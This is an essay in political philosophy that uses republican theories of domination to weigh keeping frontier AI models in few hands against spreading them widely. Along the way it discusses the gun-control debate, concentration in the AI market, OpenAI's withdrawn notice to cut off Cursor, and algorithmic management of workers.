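# Public and Private Domination in the Debate over Centralizing or Spreading Advanced AI

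## What republicans mean by public and private domination

Republicanism, in political philosophy, is the view that people are free when nobody holds unchecked power over them. The name is unrelated to any political party and refers to the Roman republic, whose writers contrasted the free citizen with the slave who lived at a master's mercy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the term now most often refers to an interpretation of that tradition based mainly on the work of the historian Quentin Skinner, and to a research program based mainly on the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit (1997) gave the first full-length account of the theory in *Republicanism*, and much of the later discussion starts from his work.

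Republicans use "domination" to mean unchecked power over people, whether the state or private parties hold it. This makes their theory useful for the current dispute over whether a few governments or companies should keep the most capable AI systems to themselves or many people should have them. Each side accuses the other of leaving ordinary people at somebody's mercy, and republicans have spent a long time working out what that means.

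### The kindly master

Roman republicans held that a slave with a kind master is unfree, even if the master gives no orders and lets him travel, work and speak as he likes. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains that the slave can do as he wishes only because the master wants him to be able to, so he is still subject to the master's will. This differs from the view that freedom means nobody gets in your way, which would make the slave as free as anyone. Pettit's modern parallels are a husband who has powers by law or culture that his wife lacks, and an employer who may fire staff at will. The point holds even if neither is unkind, and even if the husband wishes he did not have the power.

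To turn this verdict into a definition, Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts with interference. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the example of a bicycle. Someone who destroys your bicycle by running it over removes your option of riding. Someone who knifes the tire replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Someone who persuades you that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option. Penalties count as replacement because, for example, speaking out when you will lose your job for it is a different option from speaking out without that penalty. An offer you can refuse is not interference, since it adds an option and leaves the others unchanged.

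An agent dominates you in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Older writers called such power "arbitrary", which misleads modern readers because the word meant that the power was unchecked, not that its holder used it badly. Even a wise and generous king can have arbitrary power. Pettit now uses the word "uncontrolled", partly to keep this clear.

People can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that an employer could have ruined them was unfree at the time. The dominating agent, however, has to know that it can interfere. If it is unaware of its means of interfering, it cannot use them, and Pettit concludes that it does not yet have the power.

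Pettit counts power as domination of a person only when it is power over the basic liberties. Without this limit, the definition would cover cases too trivial for a theory of justice, such as the power of anyone who reaches a café before you to take the last seat. Basic liberties are the choices people need in order to flourish in their own society, such as managing their own affairs, communicating, moving house, obtaining material resources and making contracts. Everybody must be able to exercise them at the same time, so nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they please. They must also remain worthwhile when many people exercise them. A right to address an audience whenever you like would be worth little if everyone in the hall used it at once. Custom and law fix the details of these liberties, and technology changes them. The definition leaves open whether using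 a capable AI system could someday become a basic liberty.

Pettit judges how much protection is enough by what he calls the eyeball test. People have adequate protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. The test depends on reasons rather than feelings, so a timid person with nothing to fear passes it and a defiant slave fails. It does not require total protection. Trivial penalties hardly matter, and fear of disgrace may restrain a rich neighbor well enough without any law.

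The rival view is freedom as non-interference, whose best-known modern defender is Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of doors that are all open, not only the one you push. Pettit accepts the image but adds that you are still unfree if a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. *Sommario per punti* (Pettit 2000), his outline of the 1997 book for its Italian edition, presents non-domination as a third conception of liberty beside non-interference and self-mastery. Pettit also claims that his view explains law better. Jeremy Bentham thought that every coercive law takes away some liberty, whereas republicans think a good law helps to make people free. This advantage may be smaller than Pettit thinks. *Freedom and Actual Interference* argues that a law can prevent much more interference than it imposes, so defenders of non-interference can also say that it adds to freedom.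 That reply does not address the case of the kindly master, whose slave suffers no interference for a law to prevent.

### Imperium and dominium

Pettit's 1997 book adopted the Latin terms imperium, for domination by the state, and dominium, for domination by private parties. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, illustrates dominium with a gunman who has a victim in his sights, and imperium with a tax collector who calls on the subject of an absolute monarch. Pettit's later work calls the two vertical and horizontal domination, and the plain words "public" and "private" work equally well.

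Henry Richardson and James Bohman argue that a gunman is dangerous but does not dominate his victim. He can force the victim to hand over a wallet, but he cannot impose an obligation to obey, as a slaveholder could with the backing of law and custom. Blunt replies that traffickers dominate the people they hold in illegal debt bondage. No institution recognizes the trafficker's authority, yet the victim's life is hard to tell apart from slavery, which is republicans' central case of domination, so a theory that denies domination here fails on its own terms. Blunt seems right about the trafficker. A mugger who meets his victim once is a weaker case, though Pettit counts him too. The dispute matters for AI because many of the private parties people fear are criminals with no claim to authority over anyone. If Richardson and Bohman were right, a criminal could do terrible harm with a powerful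 model and republicans would have no distinctively republican objection.

The republican case for the state begins with dominium, or private domination. Without law, the strong can interfere with the weak as they please, and the weak are dominated even if some of the strong are kind. The state therefore has to take this power from the strong, through criminal, tort and contract law and special protections for spouses, workers and consumers. It can also help people defend themselves by letting them divorce or organize a strike, and provide welfare so that hunger doesn't drive them to accept almost any contract.

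In the 2026 paper, Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood, and calls law sufficient to secure citizens against one another. Two years earlier, he was more cautious, granting that law cannot usefully contain domination through gossip, bullying or mockery, and that it fails unless people are brave enough to assert their rights. The cautious view is better, because a statute against computer crime, for example, does little for the people it is meant to protect if the culprit is beyond the reach of any court.

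Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) takes up the worry that, because public protection requires a coercive state, all the freedom people enjoy may rest on a deeper subjection to that state. Pettit answers that state coercion need not dominate anyone, provided that citizens share equally in controlling it. A state can fail this condition while policing employers and muggers very well, so republicans assess private and public domination separately. Pettit did so when the Spanish prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero invited him in 2004 to assess his government by republican standards. According to Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit looked first at the government's policies against private domination and then at those against public domination.

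### More and less domination

Domination is a matter of degree. According to Pettit's 2024 chapter, one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can interfere in that choice with little difficulty or danger to itself. Domination is greater when the power covers more choices, such as your speech, savings and movements rather than only one of them. It is also greater when the agent can remove an option rather than attach a small penalty to it, and when the power lasts longer. A burglar has power over you for an evening, while an employer in a town with one factory has it for years. The holder's decision not to use the power does not reduce domination.

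Checks mostly deter interference without making it impossible. Under a law against assault, your neighbor can still hit you, but he risks prison. A check can also be partial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a society that lets one man put another in the stocks but not whip him. The victim is still badly off, but the other man no longer decides alone what to do to him, and on some accounts that already reduces the domination. Republicans give much less weight to self-restraint. In the 2012 book, Pettit says that domination is reduced only by checks from outside the agent, or by something like a deep neurosis that disables the agent from within, so a promise to behave does not reduce it.

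Pettit treats freedom as a status, like citizenship, rather than a score added up from these dimensions. Two people can hold it equally even if one has more money and influence. This works well for identifying who in a society lacks that status. It gives much less guidance when every available arrangement leaves somebody without it, so comparing state power with private power will need further rules.

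Critics have a more basic complaint, that this definition makes domination universal. Keith Dowding pointed out that for any person, some coalition of other people could always stop them from doing something. Niko Kolodny pressed a similar objection in a 2023 book, and Pettit replies to him by distinguishing what is "possible for" an agent from the mere possibility "that" such an agent will appear. An existing agent dominates you if it can interfere with you now, depending only on what it wants. If such an agent might appear, or if somebody already around might acquire the means, you are in danger of domination but not yet dominated. That danger deserves worry in proportion to its probability. Actual power gives you a further reason for complaint, which stays the same however unlikely its use.

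Pettit gives the example of a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows the others would back him up in telling you to leave, the group dominates you as soon as you walk in. If each would gladly join in but none knows this about the rest, the group does not dominate you yet, but it could easily come to do so, perhaps after one overheard remark.

The distinction between having a power and possibly gaining it applies unevenly to AI. A company that can cut off a customer today has that power regardless of how likely it is to use it, though whether it dominates the customer depends on what basic liberty is at stake. A criminal who may one day obtain a model that may help him has only some probability of gaining power over his victims. He gains that power once he has the model and knows what it can do to them. So much of the worry about spreading AI is at first about probabilities,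 while the worry about the few who already control it is about power they have now. The worry about spreading AI can still be serious, since a likely catastrophe matters more than an unused power over something minor, but the two should not both be described as worries about domination.

### Four ways to distribute the strongest AI

Centralization means keeping the strongest AI systems under the control of a few holders. Proliferation is their spread to many holders through open release, theft or independent development. Both terms usually refer to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, which the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work) and run or modify the model on their own machines, and the developer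 cannot recall the copies.

"Centralized" can mean several things, even apart from the question of public and private. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates the concentration of development, of service and of control. A few laboratories could build all the best models but license them to hundreds of providers, or a few providers could serve billions of users who each decide what the system does for them. According to the post, development was already concentrating and service was consolidating, while control remained fairly diffuse because users choose the tasks.

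A republican would hesitate over that last judgment. A user can direct a closed model only as long as the provider allows it, which makes the provider a doorkeeper in Pettit's sense. The user has latitude, as the kindly master's slave did, although losing a chatbot matters far less than losing one's liberty. Widespread use of a model therefore doesn't show that power over it is widespread, and the republican test for domination concerns power.

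Four broad arrangements are worth keeping apart.

| Arrangement | Who controls the strongest models | Domination to fear first |
|---|---|---|
| One government | A single state, which builds the models or takes them over | Public: officials with a tool that citizens cannot match |
| A few firms | Companies that offer closed models on their own terms | Private: firms over customers, workers and competitors |
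| Many holders | Anyone with the skill and hardware, using open-weight, stolen or home-built models | Private: criminals and others over whoever is exposed to them |
| A mixture under public rules | Firms and other holders, within limits that the law sets for the most dangerous systems | Either kind, depending on who writes and enforces the rules |

The rows for one government and for a few firms both describe centralization, but the first risks public domination (imperium) and the second private domination (dominium). Transferring the models from companies to a ministry would leave them just as centralized and replace dominium with imperium. Wide distribution would not remove the state, which would hold powerful AI like everyone else and still have its police and tax office. Many holders of roughly equal strength might also dominate one another, which Andreas Schmidt calls mutual domination,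 though some republicans do not count this as domination.

### The argument for some centralization

With these terms it is possible to state a republican argument for keeping the strongest AI in few hands, step by step.

1. As powerful AI spreads, many private parties gain the power to interfere with other people's basic liberties, and nothing reliably checks them.
2. By Pettit's definition, anyone who has unchecked power to interfere with other people's basic liberties dominates them, even without ever using it.
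3. So the spread of powerful AI creates private domination.
4. A just society, on republican principles, protects its members against private domination, and does so mainly through law.
5. Once a powerful model has spread, laws against misusing it protect people too little. Keeping the strongest systems with few holders protects them better.
6. Those few holders, public or private, will themselves dominate people unless somebody checks them.
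7. Citizens can check a few holders well enough that less domination remains than the spread would have caused.
8. So non-domination favors some centralization.

Pettit supplies the definition in step 2, the duty to protect in step 4 and the warning about guardians in step 6. Steps 1, 5 and 7 are claims about AI and institutions that extend his theory to a case he did not write it for, so someone could accept all of *Republicanism* and still reject those three steps.

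Step 1 treats "might gain" as if it meant "gain". If most people who download a model could not hurt anyone with it, or could already do so without it, then the number of downloads is a poor measure of domination, and the step becomes a claim about probabilities. Step 2 would then no longer apply to most of the cases step 1 was meant to cover. One could rebuild the argument around the risk of domination, but would then have to weigh that risk against power that a government or a company actually holds.

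Step 7 makes that comparison, and the argument depends on it more than on any other premise. It assumes that the domination under a handful of well-checked holders and the domination they prevent can be measured on one scale, and that the checks will exist. The conclusion depends on both assumptions. The conclusion is also deliberately vague, since "some centralization" could mean a state monopoly, a cartel of companies, or rules for only a small number of dangerous models. A reader who accepts all eight steps might still oppose every centralizing plan now proposed, on the ground that none of them includes the checks that step 7 assumes.

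## Widespread gun ownership and whether equal power can still dominate

Republican theorists were debating private gun ownership before people worried about downloadable AI. The fullest treatment is Andreas Schmidt's 2018 paper *Domination without Inequality?*, which defends gun control on republican grounds. It bears on the first step of the argument for centralizing AI, the claim that spreading a dangerous capability puts people in one another's power. It also challenges a common hope among those who favor spreading AI, that nobody is at anyone's mercy if everybody has the capability.

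### The matched gunslingers

Schmidt imagines a Wild West town where everyone is an extremely good shot. Whoever shoots first will almost certainly kill. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law punishes the killer. Nobody has more power than anybody else, yet each can kill anyone he meets, at will and with impunity. That fits Pettit's definition of domination, so Schmidt concludes that the townspeople dominate one another, which he calls mutual domination.

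The conclusion that equals can dominate each other departed more from the usual way of thinking about domination than from its definition. In his 2026 paper, Pettit still refers to asymmetries of power when he explains the purpose of law, and he describes the state of nature as a place where some people have power over others. But his definition requires only that an agent can interfere more or less at will, whatever the relative power of the two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy used to list among the basic features of domination that it "involves" imbalances of power. Since a revision in September 2025, it has said that domination "typically" does.

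Many theorists thought that equal power would by itself prevent domination. If you have as much power over me as I have over you, you can threaten to retaliate, and that threat checks my power. People who favor an armed citizenry often reason this way too. Schmidt therefore has to show that the threat of retaliation is too weak a check, which requires an account of what it is to control someone else's power.

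He distinguishes three kinds of control over interference. Preventive control lets you keep it from starting, abortive control lets you stop it once it is under way, and responsive control only lets you act afterwards, such as by punishing the offender or getting compensation. He uses a sweets cabinet and a bike as examples. A parent can lock the cabinet, pull the child's hand out of it, or cancel tomorrow's dessert once the sweets are gone. If a neighbor rides off on your bike, responsive control may be enough, because the neighbor can return the bike or pay for it.

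In the Wild West town you have almost none of this. You can't see into the other man's mind, so you don't know when to prevent the shot. You can't stop the bullet once he fires, because it is too fast. You can't respond afterward, because you will be dead, and nobody will respond for you. Threatening to retaliate fails for the same reason.

Each gunslinger can protect himself by shooting everyone else first or by barricading himself at home, but he is still dominated. In the same way, a slave strong enough to kill his sleeping master is still a slave. If you can stop others from interfering only by killing them or by giving up the life you wanted to protect, you still depend on their goodwill in your daily life.

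The argument is harder to make about real countries with many guns, because they have police and courts. A murderer there risks prison, and republican theorists think the same threat is usually enough to stop a neighbor from dominating you with his fists. Anyone making the argument has to explain why that threat isn't enough when he has a gun.

Schmidt's best available reply is that guns differ from fists in degree. You can dodge a punch, run away, shout for help or hit back, so the law is one protection among several. Against a gun at close range, the law is almost the only protection, and it deters only people who think about prison before they shoot. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, who also opposes private guns, worried for this reason about "any lunatic" with a weapon. The reply is good, but it implies that domination by armed neighbors is much milder in a law-governed country than in the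 Wild West. It also applies to some extent to cars, which can kill just as quickly. Guns and cars differ partly in how useful they are, which the theory of domination doesn't measure.

### Reducing power instead of equalizing it

Pettit's 1997 book describes two ways to deal with private domination. One is to make the two parties' resources more equal, so that the weaker can defend himself. The other is to set up an authority that protects both. Pettit preferred the authority, but did not treat equal strength as a form of domination in itself.

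Schmidt argues that people with equal power can still dominate one another. In a town with one armed bully, either arming everyone or disarming the bully would make people equal. Someone who objects only to inequality has no reason, as far as domination is concerned, to prefer either remedy. But Schmidt thinks arming everyone would give the whole town the bully's power and make everybody subject to everybody else. He concludes that institutions should sometimes reduce the amount of dangerous power in a society instead of spreading it evenly.

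After a ban, the police and the army still have guns, so Schmidt also has to address the risk that the state dominates its citizens. He gives the usual republican answer that citizens can jointly control the state's weapons through elections, courts and rules on the use of force. They have no comparable way to control what millions of private owners might each decide to do. McMahan includes the same condition in his claim that people are less secure when most citizens can kill in an instant than when only a "democratically accountable police force" has guns.

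Schmidt's argument therefore depends on the police being accountable. If they answer to nobody, a ban on guns would replace mutual domination with public domination, and the argument gives no general assurance that citizens would be better off. A later section discusses whether the state's power would be worse, and by how much.

### Whether domination needs an inferior

The philosopher Callum Zavos MacRae (2024), in *Does domination require unequal power?*, argues that the matched gunslingers do not dominate each other. He grants that each depends on the other's unchecked will, but thinks the complaint against slavery and tyranny is about unequal status, not this kind of dependence.

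In his summary of the article, MacRae argues that theorists who agreed with Schmidt would face three problems. First, most of the familiar descriptions of domination would become false. Theorists call it subjugation, servitude or mastery, and they say that it stops people from standing tall and looking others in the eye, or pushes them to ingratiate themselves. None of this seems to fit two people of equal strength. Second, the concept would no longer pick out what unites the standard cases, such as the kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot, since inferior status seems to be central to all of them. Third, it would become harder to say that domination is always objectionable, because we can imagine cases of equal but unchecked power in which complaining would seem odd.

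MacRae does not claim that Schmidt's position is incoherent. A theorist may accept it and revise the concept, though MacRae thinks the revision would be more drastic than anyone has noticed. He also allows that the idea of unchecked power may explain why some inequalities of power are unjust and others are not.

The point about looking people in the eye is less damaging than it sounds, because people fail Pettit's eyeball test if they have good reason for fear or deference. The gunslingers have no reason to defer, since neither ranks above the other, but they have good reason to fear each other. In the standard cases fear and deference go together, so nobody had to say which one the test was about. Schmidt's town has fear without deference. Since Pettit's wording is "or", fear alone is enough to fail the test, and the town counts as a case of domination.

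The claim about the standard cases also has a reply, which Pettit makes in answering a different critic, Niko Kolodny, who thinks that the basic evil is being ranked beneath another person. Quoting the philosopher Jake Zuehl, Pettit points out that slavery and caste are wrong in many ways at once. If so, subjection to someone's power could still be a separate wrong even though every standard case involves inferior status, because both are present each time. The same reply limits Schmidt's argument, since the standard cases don't show that unchecked power would be domination without the inferiority.

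One can also object to the gunslingers' situation without accepting Schmidt's view of equality. Schmidt uses mutual domination to argue that relational egalitarianism, the view that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, misses something that republicans can see. *Republicanism and/or Relational Egalitarianism?* (Bengtson 2022) replies that, on a plausible understanding, relational egalitarianism objects to mutual domination too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bengtson thinks the examples involve unequal power. The gunslingers could fit this description, since even if they are equal over a lifetime, one is at the other's mercy once the other has drawn.

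Even if MacRae is right, the town is just as dangerous, and its residents still have every reason to want the guns gone. But the reply matters for the argument about AI, which compares amounts of domination. If equal power never dominates, a world where everyone had equally strong AI would contain danger but no private domination from that source. Putting the same systems in a few hands would create an inequality, and so perhaps domination. A centralizer who accepts MacRae's view would then have to argue mainly from safety, while one who accepts Schmidt's can claim that spreading the technology makes people less free.

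### Meeting the strong on equal terms

In *The new gun rights*, a newspaper opinion piece defending gun rights, Ryan W. Davis (2020) accepts for the sake of argument the republican idea that people are unfree when others could interfere with them, but he rejects the claim that gun owners dominate one another. If they did, he says, they would approach each other with fear and suspicion, and they don't. There is no evidence that people in Wyoming, where guns are common, feel more dominated by one another than people in Connecticut, where guns are scarce.

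As it stands, this argument fails because people can be dominated without feeling it. A better argument is that if the norms among gun owners in Wyoming are strong, they may serve the same purpose as law, as Pettit allows, and leave the neighbors with no good reason for fear. Settling that would require figures on who gets shot, by whom and in what circumstances, but Davis reports only that gun owners tend to like one another.

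Davis's historical evidence is stronger. Many NAACP leaders in Mississippi in the 1960s were armed or relied on armed guards. The Deacons for Defense provided armed security for civil rights leaders against white vigilantes. Davis quotes one leader as saying, "The showing of a weapon stops many things." These people faced private domination that the state would not prevent and that its officials sometimes supported. They could not rely on a democratically accountable police force because they didn't have one.

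Schmidt can accept all this. His argument concerns what good institutions should do, and a victim whom the institutions have abandoned may well be freer with a gun than without. But the Mississippi case does show that the order of reforms matters, because disarming people before reforming the police would leave them with neither guns nor police protection, perhaps for a long time.

The libertarian essay *Treating on Equal Terms* focuses on the power of the state. It takes its title from the writer Dora Marsden, who held that an unarmed population under an armed government lives in slavery, and that "to be free is to have the power to treat on equal terms." The essay's example is a traffic stop in February 1967, when police asked Huey Newton of the Black Panthers what he was going to do with his gun, and Newton asked the officer what he was going to do with his own. The essay also accuses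 supporters of gun control of a double standard, because they assume that private owners will respond badly to temptation but that officials will behave justly. It argues that officials have weaker incentives to restrain themselves, since they rarely face consequences for violence.

The criticism of the double standard is fair, and it applies to any centralizing plan whose author does not say who checks those who hold power. The essay's main statistic is less persuasive. The essay compares killings by American police in one year with deaths in mass shootings over many years, and finds that the police killed far more people. But it leaves out ordinary gun murders, which kill many more Americans than either.

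Private guns are also a poor way of controlling a state. Even in the essay's account, the Panthers got only "a kind of parity" with the police. Being able to frighten a government would not give people an equal share in directing it, which Pettit requires of a state that does not dominate. Those with the most guns and the greatest willingness to use them would have the most influence, and everyone else would depend on them. Arms can help people resist a tyrant or protect those whom officials have deserted, but they do not give citizens the control that republicans want.

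### Are AI models like guns?

People often compare releasing a powerful model to handing out weapons. Schmidt's argument helps show more exactly where the comparison holds, because the argument depends on particular facts about guns. A gun kills too quickly for the victim to stop it, and a state can take it away.

AI models mostly differ from guns in how quickly and reliably they can be used to kill. Anyone with a loaded gun can kill a person nearby within a second, and he knows it. Someone who downloads a model has a tool of uncertain use, and may not yet know whom he could hurt with it. Much of the harm he might do, such as fraud or breaking into a computer, takes several steps, and a bank can freeze a payment or an administrator can disconnect a machine along the way. Victims and those who protect them therefore often have abortive control, the power to stop an attack after it begins,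 which people in the Wild West lack. Pathogens may be an exception. If a model could help somebody make and release a dangerous one, nobody could stop the result, and it could reach far more victims than a gunman could. A later section examines the evidence on how much models help criminals.

However, a gun threatens people near its owner, who may know him or at least see him coming, whereas an attack through a computer can come from anywhere. Norms like those Wyoming gun owners may share would do little to restrain a stranger on another continent.

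Schmidt also has to stipulate that everybody in his town shoots equally well, but people who hold the same AI model do not have equal power. Some have more computers, money and skill, and one holder with enough hardware can run thousands of copies at once. Wide release would therefore probably produce a mixture of mutual exposure and inequality, and even MacRae could call some of that domination.

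The strongest point in favor of spreading AI is that it can protect people without putting anyone else at risk. A gun protects its owner mostly because he can threaten to shoot somebody, so each gun bought for defense adds to the power that other people have to fear. A model can provide preventive control instead, such as by finding a flaw in a hospital's software so that the hospital can fix it, or by flagging a fraudulent message before anyone pays.

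Yet a model that can find a flaw for the owner can also find it for an attacker, and owners are often slow to make repairs. Defenders also don't always need a model of their own. A hospital can use a closed model through its developer's service, much as a town can have a police force without arming every resident. This works as long as the developer serves everyone who needs protection. A downloadable model would protect people whom the developer refuses, who have reason to distrust it, or whose own government pressures it, much as the Deacons' guns protected people in the 1960s.

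AI models are much easier to copy than guns. A factory has to make every gun, but a thief can take a perfect copy of a model while the developer keeps the original, and one public release can create any number of holders within days at almost no cost. Gun control relies heavily on limiting sales, which does little once copies of a model have spread. The best opportunity to restrict a model comes before its release, when people know least about what it can do. With guns, lawmakers can watch what happens for a few years and then change the rules.

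Schmidt's Wild West example assumes that killers go unpunished. That assumption may fit AI better than guns, because AI attacks can be harder to trace. A killer in a real town leaves a body, a bullet and often a witness, so the police have a fair chance of finding him. Someone who attacks through a chain of rented or hijacked computers in other countries may never be identified. When nobody knows who did it, the courts can't punish the attacker, which weakens responsive control. The victim can't retaliate either, so equal power doesn't deter the attack. An equal distribution of powerful models would therefore do little to make people check one another, even when the victim survives and has the means to hit back.

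Schmidt's remedy of reducing dangerous power assumes that somebody can reduce it. Governments can do this with guns, though imperfectly. Australia bought back large numbers of newly banned firearms after the 1996 Port Arthur massacre. Each gun handed in leaves one fewer in circulation, so a program that collects half the guns still does roughly half the job. But if a state deletes half the copies of an AI model, anyone who has kept one can replace them all overnight.

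Banning possession of an open-weight model after its release would remove it mostly from people who obey the law, including those who would use it for defense, and leave it with those who don't. Gun owners have long made this complaint about gun control, and it applies better to open-weight models than to guns. Enforcing such a ban seriously would require large-scale searches of private computers, which would give the state a new power over everyone's communications and papers, even if it found few copies. Restricting the chips and data centers needed to run the largest models would be less intrusive, but it would not affect models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

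## A few companies holding the strongest closed models

A handful of companies hold the strongest closed AI models and everyone else uses them on those companies' terms, whereas the gun debate is about what people can do to one another once a dangerous capability has spread. Writers on AI often fail to distinguish two kinds of private power that this concentration creates. A company that develops a model has power over whoever depends on it, because it can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. A company that only uses a model, such as an employer that scores its staff with one, may gain power over people who have never dealt with the developer. Breaking up the AI industry would reduce developers' power over their customers much more than employers' power over their workers.

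### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use AI models from several developers. In June 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI company xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in stock, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The purchase closed on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the last day. Until then, Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models but get no new ones, such as its forthcoming flagship, Astra.

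OpenAI explained in a public statement, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. It acknowledged that the decision would affect programmers most.

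OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access when the deadline came, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). OpenAI said the deal strengthens protections around how customers use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

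If freedom is non-interference, the programmers' freedom was barely affected. OpenAI said it would withhold its newest models for a while, and then it supplied them. A republican would point out that OpenAI could have gone through with the cut-off, and that the programmers had no part in the decisions and kept their access only because two companies came to terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained its change of mind and repeats some guesses by TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants to raise its revenue before going public.

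Still, this is a weak case of domination. Pettit counts only power over basic liberties, and the programmers could still earn a living. They could have used OpenAI's models in the editor with their own accounts, at standard prices, or chosen another developer's model from the same menu. Shah and Kalia reported that within hours Anthropic offered Cursor more computing capacity for its Claude models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor's co-founder put OpenAI's share of its customers at only 5 percent, though he had reason to play down the loss.

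The contract also checked OpenAI's power by limiting when it could cancel and giving Cursor eleven weeks to prepare. But it protected Cursor, which could negotiate, and any protection for the programmers was a side effect. A small company buying access on standard terms would have had much less bargaining power than SpaceX did.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the outcome. The consultancy IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that withdrawing the models would help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, and turn access to models into a weapon against competitors. OpenAI may still have acted entirely for the reasons it gave, but outsiders can't tell, and nothing in the arrangement required it to convince anyone else that those reasons were good.

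### How concentrated the market is

Most published market share figures come from investors, resellers or the developers themselves. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and the estimate is now a year old.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding up the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. On Menlo's figures, the three leaders contribute 2,770, and the remaining 12 percent could add at most 144. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Menlo has an interest in Anthropic's rank, but that matters less here because the total stays the same if the three companies trade places.

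Spending is an imperfect guide to use, however. People who run open-weight models on their own computers pay the developers nothing, so the figures don't count them, and Menlo's estimate leaves out the public's use of chatbots. Although the market has few sellers, customers do leave, and shares change quickly. Menlo estimated OpenAI's share at 50 percent in 2023 and Anthropic's at 12 percent, and OpenAI lost nearly half its share over the next two years.

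### Free to leave any master

Some republicans think being able to leave is enough protection. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), Pettit argued that no employer is anybody's master in a well-functioning labor market, because a worker whom one employer treats arbitrarily can work for another. Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) makes competition and easy exit the main republican remedy for private power. On this view, the speed of Anthropic's offer shows that the programmers were never at OpenAI's mercy.

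American labor republicans faced this argument in the nineteenth century. The Knights of Labor, then the country's largest union, accepted that a wage worker could leave any particular master, but argued that he could not leave all of them, because he had no land or tools and had to work for somebody. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who revived their ideas in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), calls this structural domination. The distribution of property forces workers as a group to work for employers as a group, even though each worker may choose which employer.

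Pettit's definition makes this hard to accept as it stands, because it requires an agent who can interfere at will, and a distribution of property isn't an agent. A labor republican can reply that each employer is an agent. The distribution of property explains why a worker must put himself under some employer's power, and that employer then has power over him in the ordinary sense. Being able to leave reduces that power only to the extent that the next job is better. If all employers demand the same long hours, changing jobs won't shorten them.

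Customers of AI companies are in a better position than wage workers because most of them don't yet need a frontier model. Losing access to all frontier models would inconvenience a student and cost a software company a lot of money, but few people would go hungry. That could change if employers, schools and public offices come to assume that everyone has such a model. Pettit's definition leaves open whether access might become a basic liberty, and that question would then matter a good deal.

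The point about identical terms already applies. The large developers all reserve the right to suspend accounts and retire models, so a customer who switches developers is subject to the same powers. Competition pushes developers to improve prices and quality and to change rules that annoy many customers. It does little for a customer whom all the developers would rather not serve, such as a researcher whose legitimate work every company's filters flag as dangerous.

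The companies also depend on one another. Clubic, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centers. If so, Anthropic, which stood ready to replace OpenAI as a supplier to Cursor, depends on Cursor's owner for computing. This means there are fewer independent choices than companies, though it is not evidence of collusion.

Laws can make it easier to leave a provider. The European Union's Data Act, for example, requires cloud providers to help customers switch. Open-weight models would go further by giving customers an alternative that no provider can take away, but criminals would have it too.

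### Employers and sellers who use AI

The labor republicans' argument applies fully when an employer uses AI to manage people, because workers do need a job. Employers had power over their workers long before AI, but automated management can increase it. Software can watch every worker all day, which no foreman could do, and can record how long someone spends in the toilet or how cheerful he sounds on the telephone. Automated management can also weaken checks on employers' power, because a worker who doesn't know why a system gave him a low score will find it hard to show a court that the reason was illegal.

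Uber drivers in Europe have had this problem. Uber removed several of them from its platform after its software flagged them for fraud, and said that staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human review was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. The drivers could go to court because European data protection law gives people rights against purely automated decisions that seriously affect them.

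In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), the philosopher of technology Jonne Maas gives a republican account of such digital domination. Maas starts from the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi's idea that power comes from dependence. If you need something to reach your goals and I can provide or withhold it, I have power over you. Maas distinguishes the developers who build a system, the users who deploy it, such as a hospital or a bank, and the end-users whom its outputs affect. End-users depend on both developers and users. This dependence becomes domination when end-users have no way to hold the other two groups to account, and Maas thinks they mostly have none. As remedies, Maas proposes outside audits and designing systems so that people can contest their outputs.

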